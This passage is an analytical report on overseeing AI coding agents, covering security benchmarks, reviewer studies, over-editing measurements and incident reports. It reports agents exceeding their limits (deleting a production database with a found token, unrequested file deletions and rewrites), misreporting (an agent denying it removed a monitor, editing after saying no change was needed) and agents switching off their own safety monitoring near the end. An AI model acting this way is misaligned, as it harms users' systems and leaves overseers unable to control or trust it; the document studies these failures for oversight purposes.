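- requested and harmless: the column of email addresses
- requested and harmful: the name that a spreadsheet runs as a formula
- unrequested and harmless: the extra tests
- unrequested and harmful: a package that contains malicious code

Unrequested material may well be harmful more often than requested material, which would make it a sensible place to start looking. But a ban on everything unrequested would remove the extra tests, and it would let through the formula, the one-sided summary and the mailing to people who had opted out. Nobody could follow it strictly, because every program involves choices that the request doesn't mention, such as the order of the rows. Schneider points out that policies can be made stricter until, in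 the extreme case, they permit no runs at all.

The table lists the evidence that each class requires and the question that reaches it.

| Class of harm | What the overseer must observe | Question that reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Unrequested content | The request and the complete output | Was everything there requested? |
| Harmful property of the requested part | The output in use, in its real surroundings | Is anything there harmful? (Also "Was everything there requested?" if the harm lies in a choice the request left open) |
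| Side effects | The system before and after the work, and a log of actions | Was everything there requested? (asked about changes and actions too) |
| Omission or emphasis | The source, and what the reader will use the output for | Is anything there harmful? (Also "Is everything requested there?" if the request names the missing point) |
| Harm to third parties | The people affected, and what they want or are entitled to | Is anything there harmful? |
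| Harm across many outputs | A long series of outputs, or pairs of runs | Is anything there harmful? (asked about the whole set) |

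## Code review: vulnerable code that passes the tests

A patch (a set of changes to existing code) from an AI coding system usually has to pass tests of the requested function and regression tests before another developer reads it. Neither kind of test normally includes an attack, so both tend to miss vulnerabilities, which are flaws an attacker can exploit, and the developer reading the patch has to find them.

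How many vulnerable patches get through therefore depends on two numbers. Let v be the share of vulnerable patches among those that pass the tests. Let r be the reader's recall, here the share of vulnerable patches in which he finds the flaw. If he rejects every patch in which he finds one, the share of test-passing patches that are vulnerable and that he nevertheless approves is

v × (1 − r)

Researchers have measured v and r in separate studies.

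### Features that people once got wrong

*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured v with SusVibes, a benchmark of 186 requests for new features taken from 100 open-source projects. "Vibe coding" means describing a program in plain language and accepting the resulting code with little review.

Each task starts from a real security repair. A developer once wrote a feature that contained a vulnerability, and somebody later fixed it and added tests for it. Zhao and colleagues go back to the version before the repair, remove the feature and have a language model write a request for it. An AI agent, which can read and edit files and run programs, then has to write the feature again. A task enters the benchmark only if the tests give these results on three versions of the project:

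| Version of the project | Functional tests | Security tests |
|---|---|---|
| Feature removed | fail | fail |
| Original feature, with the vulnerability | pass | fail |
| Repaired feature | pass | pass |

People also checked every security test and rewrote those that accepted only one solution, so an agent can prevent the attack in its own way.

The agent framework SWE-agent, running the 2025 model Claude 4 Sonnet, passed the functional tests in 57.0% of the tasks. It passed both sets in 11.8%. The share of insecure solutions among those that passed the functional tests was therefore

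v = 1 − 11.8/57.0 = 79.3%

About 106 solutions passed the functional tests, but only about 22 of those were secure. Zhao and colleagues tested 12 combinations of framework and model, and none solved more than 12.9% of the tasks both correctly and securely.

A human developer got the security wrong in every one of these tasks, so they aren't typical programming work. By construction, the original human versions would score 100% on the functional tests and 0% on the security tests. The 79.3% figure shows that where a security mistake is easy to make, passing the functional tests is very weak evidence that nobody made it. Because of how the tasks were chosen, the figure is not an estimate for ordinary patches and doesn't show that agents are more careless than people.

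Models that were better at programming didn't reliably write more secure code. With SWE-agent, Gemini 3 Pro passed the functional tests in 37.1% of the tasks, compared with 18.3% for its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. But on tasks that all four tested models could solve, 21.4% of Gemini 3 Pro's solutions were secure, while 30.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's were.

### A password check that answers too quickly

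In one task from Django, a framework for building websites, the agent had to write the function that checks a password at login. Websites normally store a hash of each password, a scrambled version that nobody can easily turn back into the original. The function hashes the password the visitor enters and compares the result with the stored hash. Hashing is deliberately slow, so that attackers can't try millions of passwords.

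Some accounts have no usable password, for example because their owners log in through another service. A password check on such an account always fails, so the agent's function returned "no" immediately. This looks sensible, and it passed the functional tests. The secure version does some hashing anyway and ignores the result.

The reason is timing. Suppose hashing takes 200 milliseconds, and the website also does it for usernames that don't exist. Anna has an account without a usable password. With the agent's version, an attempt to log in as Anna fails after 5 milliseconds, while one with an invented name fails after 200. An attacker with a list of names can therefore find out that Anna has an account. Zhao and colleagues note that such information helps with targeted spam, phishing and attempts to log in using passwords stolen elsewhere.

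Both versions always give the right answer, so comparing answers won't reveal the difference. The agent's version violates noninterference, but an overseer could detect this through testing only by comparing two runs and treating response time as part of the output. A developer reading the diff could also find the problem if she knew why the hashing is necessary. If she asked only whether the request called for every line, she might delete the hashing from the secure version because it seems to do nothing.

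### Other benchmarks

*DualGauge* (Patir, Guo and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of two programs that respond to an attack in the same way. Both receive a file path they should not follow, return nothing and exit normally. One program rejects the path, while the other tries to open the file and fails. The second program would presumably have opened the file on a computer where it exists. To catch such cases, DualGauge records which of a program's statements ran. A language model then judges whether the attack did something the program should have prevented, so the security scores depend on that model's judgement.

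The benchmark has 307 tasks, each with a description but no existing code. Patir and colleagues tested ten models in three programming languages. The strongest model wrote code that was both correct and secure for fewer than 15% of the tasks in each language, although in Python it solved nearly 39% when security was ignored. They also tested three coding agents, and two of them did no better than a comparable model without agent tools.

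*SecureAgentBench* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses tasks closer to a programmer's daily work. An agent has to change an existing project, which averages more than half a million lines of code, and each task has an average of 434 functional tests. To check security, Chen and colleagues run an input that crashes the program if a known vulnerability is present, then use a scanner to search the code for suspicious patterns. The best of nine combinations of agent and model solved 15.2% of the 105 tasks correctly and securely, and the average was 9.2%. About 70% of the functionally correct solutions had a security problem. For about a third of these, the only evidence was a scanner warning, which may be a false alarm. The best result rose to 23.8% in a later version, SecureVibeBench, which included newer models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

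In one of these tasks, the flaw was part of the request. The project is rawspeed, a library that decodes photos from digital cameras. The request was to raise any value below the permitted minimum, but only to add an assertion for values above the maximum. A failed assertion stops the program, so a manipulated photo that produces too high a value can crash it. An agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed the request exactly, and its solution was vulnerable. An agent with DeepSeek-V3.1 also lowered the values that were too high, which nobody had asked for, and its solution was secure. A reviewer who checked the patches only against the request would have found more to object to in the secure one.

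Extra code can do harm too. In another task, an agent added an unrequested step that uses a system command to create the output folder if it is missing. The scanner warned that an attacker might be able to insert other commands.

*Veracode Finds AI-Generated Code Still Struggles With Security* (Underhill, 2026) reports figures from Veracode, a security company that sells code-testing tools. Nearly 100% of the generated programs compiled, but only about 56% passed the security check. GPT-5.5, the best of 11 models on the company's summer leaderboard, reached 68%. Veracode benefits from alarming numbers. The gap between 100% and 56% also doesn't measure v, because compiling is a much weaker requirement than passing functional tests. The differences between types of flaw are more informative. Models avoided SQL injection, in which an attacker slips commands into a database query, in about 83%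 of cases. They avoided log injection, in which an attacker forges entries in a program's log, in only about 12%.

### Newer models

Most of the agents in these benchmarks ran on models from 2025, and later models do better. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) compared 32 models from seven developers, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 119 short tasks whose descriptions involve a risky operation but never mention security. The study ran 380,800 generated programs. In every model family, the newest release wrote more code that was both correct and secure than the oldest did, but some correct programs were still insecure. Log injection remained a problem for most models, which supports Veracode's figure. The newest proprietary models also reintroduced some memory and integer errors that their predecessors had avoided.

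For a late-2026 agent, *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* gives the most encouraging numbers. In *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026), the agent Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 5.5, worked on 48 tasks in five separate sessions each. With instructions that concerned only function, 94.2% of its solutions were functionally correct and 86.7% were also secure. This gives

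v = 1 − 86.7/94.2 ≈ 8%

That is about a tenth of the value for Claude 4 Sonnet on SusVibes. The tasks were different, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the model.

The existing code in a project also affects v. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* with models that included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. They removed a piece of code from real C and C++ projects and had agents write it again. Each of the 20 tasks came in two versions. In one, similar code elsewhere in the project contained the check that prevents a memory error, and in the other that code was less secure. The request was identical, but the share of secure solutions was on average 35.4 percentage points lower in the second version. In a more artificial experiment, agents wrote new web applications next to unrelated, insecure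 ones. The share of solutions that were both correct and secure was only 3.4 points lower than with no neighbouring applications.

Sun and colleagues then questioned the agents about their vulnerable solutions. When asked to explain the code, the agents in 76.5% of cases attributed the insecure choice to similar code elsewhere. When asked to review it instead, they identified the vulnerability in 69.9% of cases. So the agents could often recognise flaws they had just written, but they apparently didn't use that knowledge while trying to complete the task and match the project's style, as reviewers normally want.

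### Reviewers who are told to look for security problems

Human reviewers also overlook flaws that they could recognise. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) ran an online experiment in which 150 people reviewed the same 160 lines of Java code for registering users on a website. Most of the reviewers were professional programmers, and 71% had at least three years of professional experience. The researchers told everyone to assume that the code compiled and passed all its tests.

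They had planted two vulnerabilities. When a database command failed, the program wrote the command, including the user's email address and unencrypted password, to a log file. It also hashed passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can break quickly. Two security engineers had found both flaws in a trial review.

Braz and colleagues randomly assigned the participants to four groups. One group received no special instruction. Another received a definition of a vulnerability and was told that the researchers were interested in security issues. The other two groups received the same security instruction and a checklist. One checklist had 22 questions, some irrelevant to the code, and the other had seven, all relevant.

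| Instruction | Reviewers | Found the password in the log | Found the use of MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Look for security issues | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| The same, with 22 questions | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| The same, with 7 questions | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

The simple security instruction had a large effect, and neither checklist significantly improved on it. Braz and colleagues write that instructed reviewers were eight times more likely to find a vulnerability, but this is a ratio of odds, and the ratio of shares is smaller. Counting both flaws together, reviewers without an instruction found 8 of 66 (12%), and reviewers with only the security instruction found 44 of 82 (54%), a share more than four times as large.

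Suppose 1,000 patches pass their tests and 80 of them are vulnerable, which matches the v of 8% for Sonnet 5.5. Reviewers would approve about 70 of the 80 with a recall of 12%, and about 37 with a recall of 54%. In this example, one added sentence would prevent almost half of the vulnerable approvals. This is only an illustration, because the two studies used different code and flaws.

Braz and colleagues also asked the participants why they had missed the flaws. Among those without a security instruction, the most common reason for missing the password in the log was that they were concentrating on other things, such as the structure or readability of the code. The only one who found it worked at a bank that regularly warns its staff about this mistake. The most common reason for missing the MD5 flaw was a lack of knowledge. Others thought security was someone else's job, and one wrote,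 "I would assume there would be some separate security assessment."

An instruction can direct reviewers' attention without giving them the knowledge to recognize a flaw. A reviewer who doesn't know that MD5 is broken can look at it and still approve it. This may explain why the improvement was greater for the log, where a reviewer mainly had to notice what the program was writing. The explanations are less reliable than the detection rates, however, because participants gave them after learning where the flaws were.

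An experiment with radiologists separates attention from knowledge more clearly. In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again* (2013), the psychologists Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe had radiologists search lung scans for nodules, small lumps that may be cancerous. They had inserted a picture of a gorilla, much larger than a nodule, into the last set of scans. Most of the radiologists didn't notice it, although they all knew what a gorilla looks like and eye tracking showed that many had looked directly at it. Code reviewers are in a somewhat better position, because finding flaws is part of their job, whereas radiologists don't expect to find a gorilla in a lung. But a reviewer who is checking whether a patch fulfills the request may similarly read a dangerous line without noticing the danger.

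It is harder to explain why the checklists failed. Some participants read the list only after finishing the review, and others didn't know enough to answer its questions correctly. Of the 76 who received one, 32 called it helpful. Perhaps the instruction had already directed their attention to security, so the list added little. The experiment also had too few participants to rule out a small benefit, especially for the seven questions and MD5.

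Participants who spent longer on the review were more likely to find the password in the log, and those with longer interruptions were less likely to find it. Real patches are often longer than 160 lines, and developers now have many more of them to read.

### Reminding the agent that writes the code

Chen and colleagues tested whether a sentence about security, which helps reviewers so much, also helps the agent. Using their best combination on SecureAgentBench, they told the agent to choose a safer alternative with the same functionality if a requirement introduced a security risk. It solved 16 of the 105 tasks correctly and securely both with and without this reminder. The reminder made the agent deliberate and test more, so it ran into its time and cost limits more often, and the number of tasks in which it delivered nothing rose from two to six. But they tested only this one combination,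 and a small improvement could have gone unnoticed.

The SusVibes results support the same conclusion. The agents that produced the 79.3% figure had already received a general reminder to consider security. Zhao and colleagues then tried two more specific methods with Claude 4 Sonnet. In one, they told the agent which type of weakness the task was prone to. This raised the share of correct and secure solutions from 11.8% to 15.1%, while the share of functionally correct ones fell from 57.0% to 55.4%.

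In the other, the agent had to choose the likely weaknesses from a list before it started. The share of correct and secure solutions rose to 14.5%, but the share of functionally correct ones fell to 50.0%. The agent picked about seven types per task, although on average only about one was right, and it often missed that one. Its list was too long and incomplete, much like a general checklist for a human reviewer.

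Newer models follow such instructions better, but they face a similar trade-off. According to *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation*, when the instructions for Claude Sonnet 5.5 mentioned security, the share of its solutions that passed the security tests rose from 87.1% to 91.2%, but the share that worked correctly fell from 94.2% to 88.8%. The share that was both correct and secure rose only from 86.7% to 87.9%.

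Some of the lost functionality comes from added strictness that isn't a fault. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) examines six tasks that a model solved without security requirements but failed with them. In four of the six, the code was stricter than the task demanded. One program required passwords of at least eight characters, but the benchmark's functional test used "pass1". Another would not start with the short secret key that the benchmark supplied. A conformance check can therefore reject a patch because it is more secure than whoever wrote the tests expected.

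The same work has a more hopeful result for Claude Opus 4.5. Its solutions were both correct and secure 61% of the time without a reminder and 82% of the time with one that named the weakness. But the comparison used only 28 pairs of results, too few to confirm an effect of the size that earlier research had found.

Reviewers and agents may differ partly because an agent has to change its code to address a flaw and may break the requested function, a risk that reviewers don't face when they look for flaws. A reviewer also has specific lines to judge, whereas an agent has to foresee a flaw in code that doesn't exist yet. Still, instructions can help people who write code. Braz and colleagues describe an experiment in which 40 computer science students had to write code to store passwords. None of the 20 who received only the task stored them securely, but when the researchers asked the other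 20 for a secure solution, 12 achieved at least some security. It was obvious in that task what needed protecting, whereas the flaws in SecureAgentBench are mostly memory errors in very large projects, and a general reminder doesn't show where they might arise.

Sun and colleagues found that security hints and explicit warnings about the existing code made agents copy vulnerabilities less often but didn't eliminate the copying. The same agents recognised about 70% of the flaws in their code when asked to review it afterwards, so a separate review looks more promising than a longer request.

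Another option is to add a test for the harm to the specification. *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026) gave models the results of security tests while the models were still working, which let them repair some of the programs that had failed. The specification then covers the attack, but in the Django example someone would first have had to think of response times.

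### Language models as reviewers

Sun and colleagues measured the 70% recall only on vulnerable code. Recall alone doesn't show whether a reviewer is useful. If 2 of 100 patches are vulnerable, a model that objects to all 100 has 100% recall but 2% precision, and developers would soon ignore it. This applies to both general-purpose models and critic models trained to find faults.

In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) avoided this problem by giving models both the vulnerable and the repaired version of the same function. In a preliminary test with 30 such pairs, the model deepseek-chat judged both versions correctly in only 10. Adding facts from a static analyser, a program that examines code without running it, raised the number to 11. Presenting those facts as a checklist lowered it to 5 or 6, because the model declared more functions safe after working through the list. The checklists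 merely failed to help human reviewers.

The main study tested how far models trust such a tool when it is wrong. It covered 916 pairs of functions in C and C++, eleven model configurations and 16,572 reviews. The analyser's notes stated which safety checks protect a risky operation, such as writing to memory. Liu and Gao falsified some of these notes in two ways:

- A false assurance stated that a missing check was present.
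- A false alarm stated that an existing check was missing.

With false assurances, deepseek-chat's recall on the vulnerable functions was 11 percentage points lower than when the notes on those operations were accurate. For four of seven other models, the drop was 13 to 19 points. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy and often raised it. A false alarm prompted the model to look for the supposedly missing check, which it then found, while a false assurance gave it no reason to look. True notes improved accuracy by only about two points, which could be chance.

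This matters because patches often come with assurances, such as that all tests passed or that a scanner found no problems. Liu and Gao didn't test such assurances, and Braz and colleagues told all their participants that the tests passed, so neither study shows whether assurances make reviewers less careful. But even a truthful report of a clean scan can be weak evidence. Santos de Moura and colleagues cite a study of code from GitHub Copilot, an early AI coding assistant, in which a widely used scanner found the relevant weakness in 18% of the samples, while people who inspected the code by hand found it in 74%.

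Telling the models to treat the assurances as unproven claims worked well at first, but the improvement disappeared when Liu and Gao repeated the test on new functions. They got better results by having the model check each note against the code in a separate step, then showing it which notes had turned out to be false before it reviewed the function. When the assurances were false, this raised accuracy by 12 points on 300 new pairs, and it did no harm when they were true. The gain for a second model was half as large and could have been due to chance.

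## Unrequested edits and actions by coding agents

A security reviewer has to read all of a patch, including the parts nobody asked for. AI agents tend to write long patches, and in a recent comparison the median model's patches changed 2.33 times as many lines as human developers' patches for the same problems. Length alone doesn't show that agents edit too much, because the extra lines may be necessary. One way to find out is to remove them and see what breaks.

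### Reverting one block at a time

Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, made that comparison at Microsoft and developed a method called Delta Residue Attribution. It starts from a patch that passes the task's tests and proceeds as follows:

1. Split the patch into blocks. A block is a group of neighbouring changed lines, and a new or deleted file counts as one block.
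2. Replay the agent's recorded edits to find the step at which it wrote each block.
3. Undo one block, leave all the others in place and rerun the tests.
4. If the tests now fail, call the block needed. If they still pass, call it unneeded. Then put it back and try the next one.

For a patch with blocks u₁ to u_k, let n(u) be 1 if block u is needed and 0 if it is unneeded. The necessity precision of the patch is the share of its blocks that are needed:

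NP = (n(u₁) + … + n(u_k)) / k

Goel and colleagues illustrate this with a function that reads dates. It crashes when it receives an empty text, and the request is to make it return "None" instead. Suppose an agent submits a patch with four blocks:

| Block | What it does | Tests without it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₁ | Checks the type of the input | pass | unneeded |
| u₂ | Returns "None" for an empty text | fail | needed |
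| u₃ | Renames a variable | pass | unneeded |
| u₄ | Writes a debugging message to a log | pass | unneeded |

Here NP = (0 + 1 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 25%. The three unneeded blocks carry different risks. Renaming a variable inside a function shouldn't affect anyone who uses the program. The type check may change what happens when other code passes in a value that isn't text, and the log may record private data.

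"Unneeded" only means that these particular tests pass without the block. The method can also misjudge blocks that do the same job. If two blocks catch the empty text, the tests still pass when only one is removed, so each counts as unneeded. Removing both would bring the crash back.

### What the unneeded blocks do

Goel and colleagues applied the method to 7,660 successful runs of GitHub Copilot CLI, a command-line coding agent. The runs used 18 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. In 6,728 runs, the agent solved a task from SWE-bench Verified, the curated version of SWE-bench. The other 932 runs were on tasks from DeepSWE, a benchmark of longer tasks in five programming languages.

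On SWE-bench Verified, 61% of the extra edits were tests, 13% were documentation, and 21% were code that runs in the finished program. Counting only that code, the median model changed slightly fewer lines than the developers did. The added tests were useful, catching 68% of the small bugs that researchers planted in the patched programs, compared with 46% for the existing regression tests in the same files. On DeepSWE, where the tasks are to build whole new features, 58% of the extra edits were code.

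On average, 11% of the code blocks in an agent's patch on SWE-bench Verified were unneeded. This average gives every patch the same weight, and many patches are tiny. In a patch with only one block, that block is always needed, because undoing it restores the original fault. When all blocks are counted together, about 26% of the agents' blocks and 33% of the developers' were unneeded, according to the tests.

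The researchers then looked for effects the tests had missed. For each unneeded block, a language model wrote small scripts that called the changed code with various inputs. The researchers ran these scripts on the agent's patch, on the same patch without the block and on the developer's patch. Of the 3,559 blocks they probed, 3,151 (89%) changed the program's behaviour. A typical example is a block that makes the program report an error it used to ignore. A second model judged some of the same blocks and put the share at 81%, compared with 89% for the first.

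In 1,263 cases, or 35%, the developer's patch behaved like the agent's full patch. These blocks did something that the developer also thought necessary but no test checked. In 1,586 cases, or 45%, the developer's patch behaved as if the block were absent, so the agent had changed something that the developer left alone. The tests pass in both groups, so a reviewer can't tell the groups apart by running them.

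### Whether developers do better

By the tests alone, agents' code is slightly more necessary than developers' code on SWE-bench Verified. Eleven of the 18 models left significantly less unneeded code than the developers, and three, all of them versions of Gemini Flash, left more. On DeepSWE the two were about equal. But the result on SWE-bench Verified depends on what counts as needed:

| A code block counts as needed if | Agents' mean NP | Developers' mean NP |
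|---|---|---|
| the tests fail without it | 88.7% | 86.4% |
| the tests fail without it, or it has the same effect as the developer's patch | 92.5% | 97.0% |
| the tests fail without it, or it changes behaviour in any way | 97.8% | 97.0% |

Under the standard in the second row, the agents fall from 2.3 points ahead to 4.5 points behind. This standard favours the developers because it uses their own patches as the model answer, so any block of a developer's patch that changes behaviour automatically matches it. The third row removes this advantage and the agents are narrowly ahead again, but it also accepts every behaviour change that nobody wanted. The evidence therefore supports the concern that agents' patches often contain behaviour changes that the person who fixed the same problem saw no reason to make, but not the broader claim that agents pad their code more than people do.

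Better models don't necessarily leave less unneeded code. On SWE-bench Verified, the share of tasks a model solved was unrelated to how much unneeded code it left. On DeepSWE, models that solved more tasks left more of it.

### Removing the excess automatically

Agents wrote 83% of the 3,987 unneeded code blocks on SWE-bench Verified as part of the fix itself, and only 154 blocks while exploring or debugging. Cleaning up leftover debugging code at the end would therefore remove little of it. Stopping the agent as soon as its own tests passed also made almost no difference, because it had already written most of the unneeded code.

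Goel and colleagues tried two other remedies. Neither uses the benchmark's hidden tests, since a developer wouldn't have them. Pruning undoes each block of the agent's patch in turn and leaves it out if the agent's own tests and the project's existing regression tests still pass. In a self-audit, the model has to justify every block and drops those it can't justify. The researchers graded both remedies by the standard in the second row of the table.

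Pruning had a recall of 67% and a precision of 46%. It removed 863 blocks, of which only about 400 were unneeded, and 11% of the pruned patches no longer solved the task. Pruning also needs suitable tests, which only 2,495 of the patches had. The self-audit had a lower recall (36%) but a higher precision (66%), and it broke 1.8% of the patches.

Most of the blocks that pruning wrongly deleted had behaviour that no available test exercised. This is a serious limitation for preventing harm outside the request, because the behaviour of protective code is often untested. For instance, pruning would probably delete the extra hashing in the Django password check. A self-audit could spare such code if the model can identify its purpose, but it leaves almost two thirds of the unneeded blocks in place.

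### Files, packages and settings

Besides writing a patch, an agent can install packages, change settings, leave scratch files behind or use up computing time. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) measures such behaviour with a benchmark of about 7,400 small tasks from 115 real projects. The tasks fall into three groups: writing a missing function, managing files (for example deleting one, or moving a function to another file), and running or testing a function.

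They tested ten combinations of agent and model on 11 metrics. For each metric, the table gives the lowest and highest rates among the ten combinations, using the group of tasks where that metric reached its highest value.

| Level | What the metric counts | Tasks | Lowest to highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Invalid syntax | writing | 0% to 59% |
| Code | Unintended changes to surrounding code | writing | 0.2% to 22% |
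| Code | A changed function signature (its name and inputs) | files | 0% to 5% |
| Code | Unintended changes to given code or descriptions | writing | 2% to 59% |
| Files | Unrequested new files | running | 3% to 79% |
| Files | Reading too few files, or too many | running | 51% to 99% |
| Files | Changes to unrelated files | running | 0% to 30% |
| Files | Unrequested deletions | files | 4% to 24% |
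| System | Unnecessary changes to the environment, such as new packages | running | 0.5% to 53% |
| System | Excessive use of computing resources | writing | 0% to 35% |
| Task | Failure to do what the user asked | running | 0.5% to 98% |

Some of the highest rates are less serious than they sound. The 59% rate for changes to given code comes from tasks in which the agent had to write the code anyway, so the metric compared only the description above the function. The 79% rate for new files comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, when it was asked to run or test a function. A small test script is a sensible way to do that, even if the agent should have deleted it afterwards. Deletions are more worrying. In file tasks, Claude Code deleted something without being asked in 12% of cases, and the agent smolagents with GPT-5 did so in 24%.

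Agents differed widely even when they used the same model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, in tasks that required running or testing a function, OpenHands made unnecessary changes to the environment in 53% of cases, smolagents in 11% and Agno in 5%. Do and colleagues attribute OpenHands' many unrequested changes to its file tool, which combines reading and writing and so keeps write access even when the task only requires reading. Agno's rate was low at least partly because it accomplished so little, failing to do what the user asked in 97.5% of these tasks.

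The models tested were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3-Coder-30B and, in Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5. All date from 2025, so the rates are a poor guide to agents in late 2026. A language model scored four of the metrics. Its scores matched people's in over 90% of cases on reading, environment and resources, but in only 72% on whether the agent had done the task.

CODE-KIT, the remedy that Do and colleagues propose, will probably stay relevant longer than the rates. It gives the agent specialised tools, such as one that can change only the body of a single function. Another model reads the request and selects suitable tools and written rules. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the average of the 11 rates fell from 12.8% to 6.1% for smolagents and from 18.2% to 12.3% for OpenHands. Written rules alone, such as an instruction to inspect the relevant files first, hardly helped, with averages of 13.0% for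 smolagents and 17.0% for OpenHands.

These averages include syntax errors and failed tasks, so part of the improvement is unrelated to side effects. But unintended changes to given code fell from 11.9% to 0.3% in smolagents. OpenHands still changed unrelated files in 10.1% of cases, down from 15.2%, because the agent could still use its original file editor and the command line instead of the new tools.

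### Requests to keep refactoring

Sometimes users invite unrequested edits by leaving the scope of a task open. When they ask an agent to refactor code, which means reorganising it without changing what it does, they seldom specify when to stop. The natural way to check the result against the request is to confirm that the old tests still pass, but this doesn't limit how much code the agent rewrites.

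In *Your Wish Is My Commit*, Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues (2026) gave two agents, Codex and Claude Code, 50 short Java programs for well-known algorithms and 10 highly graded student projects. A second AI system played the user and asked for further refactoring ten times in a row, but was not allowed to name a file, a goal or a reason. Across five models and 3,000 turns, the agents left the code unchanged in only 454 turns (15%).

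On the short programs, the number of lines changed before the agent first stopped ranged from 8 times the original program's length for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31 times for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 never stopped, so its figure covers all ten turns. On the student projects, which are much longer, the range was 0.5 to 0.9 times the original length. Jiang and colleagues regard the code as clean from the start, but their quality measurements suggest that the first round was often worthwhile, since complexity fell sharply. Later rounds brought little further improvement, while the classes became more dependent on one another.

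An agent's statement that it had finished was not reliable either. On the short programs, Claude Opus 4.8 stopped earliest, after about three turns on average, but when the requests continued it started editing again and changed more lines after its first stop than any other model. On the student projects, it edited the code in 72% of the turns in which it said no change was necessary. A keyword search identified these turns, and it would also count a message like "the sorting code is already clean, so I tidied the rest".

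In the agents' defense, the user did ask for every round. Jiang and colleagues call their simulated user "semi-adversarial" and don't present these sessions as typical. But a request to continue is weak evidence that anything is left to improve, particularly when it comes from someone who can't read the code. A human colleague would probably ask what was wrong with the last version. The agents did sometimes ask for a concrete goal, in 275 of the 454 turns without an edit.

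### Outdated instruction files

Coding agents also receive instructions that the user may have forgotten. Many projects contain a file, usually called CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, that describes how the project works and its coding conventions. The agent reads this file at the start of every session. Developers update the file less often than they change the code, so it becomes outdated.

In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small Python projects in which an instruction file specifies one convention and all the existing code follows another. They requested a new feature without mentioning conventions. Claude Code (running Claude Sonnet 5.5) and Codex CLI (running GPT-6 Sol) each worked on every project twice. The agents followed the outdated file in 90% of their choices.

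Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs. It still mostly followed the file, but only in new code. Codex CLI mentioned the conflict in two of its 80 runs. In 20 runs, it rewrote existing code to match the file, typically removing about 200 lines from nine files. In one project, it replaced a list of named columns with plain text constants because the file specified them, and other code that relied on the list could no longer load it.

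The project's original tests failed in 17 of these 20 runs. Xu and Wu restored the original test files before running them, so an agent could not pass by rewriting the tests. Regression tests therefore catch most of this damage if someone protects them from the agent's edits. A test of only the new feature could easily miss the damage.

Xu and Wu attribute the behaviour to how agents receive information. The user's instruction file reaches the model as an instruction, while the code reaches it as tool output. Developers train models to prioritise instructions over tool output as a defence against prompt injection. Adding one sentence to the file, telling agents to follow the existing code in case of conflict, raised the share of choices that matched the code from 4% to 91%. No agent then rewrote existing code, and all tests passed.

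This works better than the general rules that Do and colleagues tried, perhaps because the sentence settles a specific conflict, but somebody had to know about that conflict before writing the sentence. The experiment also covers only small projects in which the code was always right and the file always wrong. If a team had just adopted a new convention and not yet converted its old code, the same sentence would make the agent follow the wrong source.

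### A deleted production database

An unwanted edit sits in a file until somebody accepts it, and version control can usually undo it, but an action on a running system takes effect immediately. On April 24, 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. According to the founder's account in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, a single call to the company's cloud provider, Railway, deleted the database and its backups in nine seconds.

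The AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) describes an agent doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of a system where developers try out changes. The agent ran into login details that didn't match and tried to solve the problem by deleting a storage volume, which was not part of its task. The resulting disruption lasted 30 hours.

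*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post by Abdelwahab on Railway's blog, gives the company's account. The agent found an access token on the user's computer and used it to order the deletion of a database, which nobody had told it to do. In Abdelwahab's view, it treated the deletion as "a reasonable step toward fixing something unrelated".

Railway has an interest in blaming the agent, but Abdelwahab also concedes faults in Railway's service. The token gave access to everything in the customer's account, far more than the work required. Deletions requested through Railway's website took effect after 48 hours and could be undone until then, but deletions requested by a program took effect immediately. Railway recovered the data and has since applied the 48-hour delay to programs too.

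A check of the finished task would have tested whether the login details matched and the software ran in the staging environment. If the agent had gone on to fix the login problem, its work would have passed even though the production database was gone. The diff would not have shown the deletion either. The company noticed because its customers depended on the database every day. If the volume had held old records that nobody opens, like the earlier exports of the customer list, the loss might have gone unnoticed for months.

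### Monitoring switched off

In October 2026, OpenAI described two cases in which its agents weakened the systems that monitor them for misbehaviour. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) summarises the company's report, and The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) names the models.

On October 3, an agent running GPT-6.1 Sol was repairing a testing system. Earlier in the session, while searching old messages in the chat program Slack, it had been told not to send any messages. The agent took this as a reason to switch off the automatic alerts to OpenAI's security team. In the other case, discovered on October 6, an agent running GPT-6 Astra had to move a program to a new setup, using another program as a reference. The reference had no monitor, so the agent removed the monitor from the program it was moving.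 It then told the user that it had not removed the monitor.

According to ABC News, both agents considered whether to preserve the safeguards, then read ordinary coding instructions as permission to weaken them. OpenAI says this could be "benign" over-persistence, meaning the agents pursued their tasks too single-mindedly, but it has no satisfying explanation yet. The Korea Times reports that the company hasn't ruled out a tendency to evade monitoring. OpenAI has also seen several other cases in which agents started software with the monitoring off.

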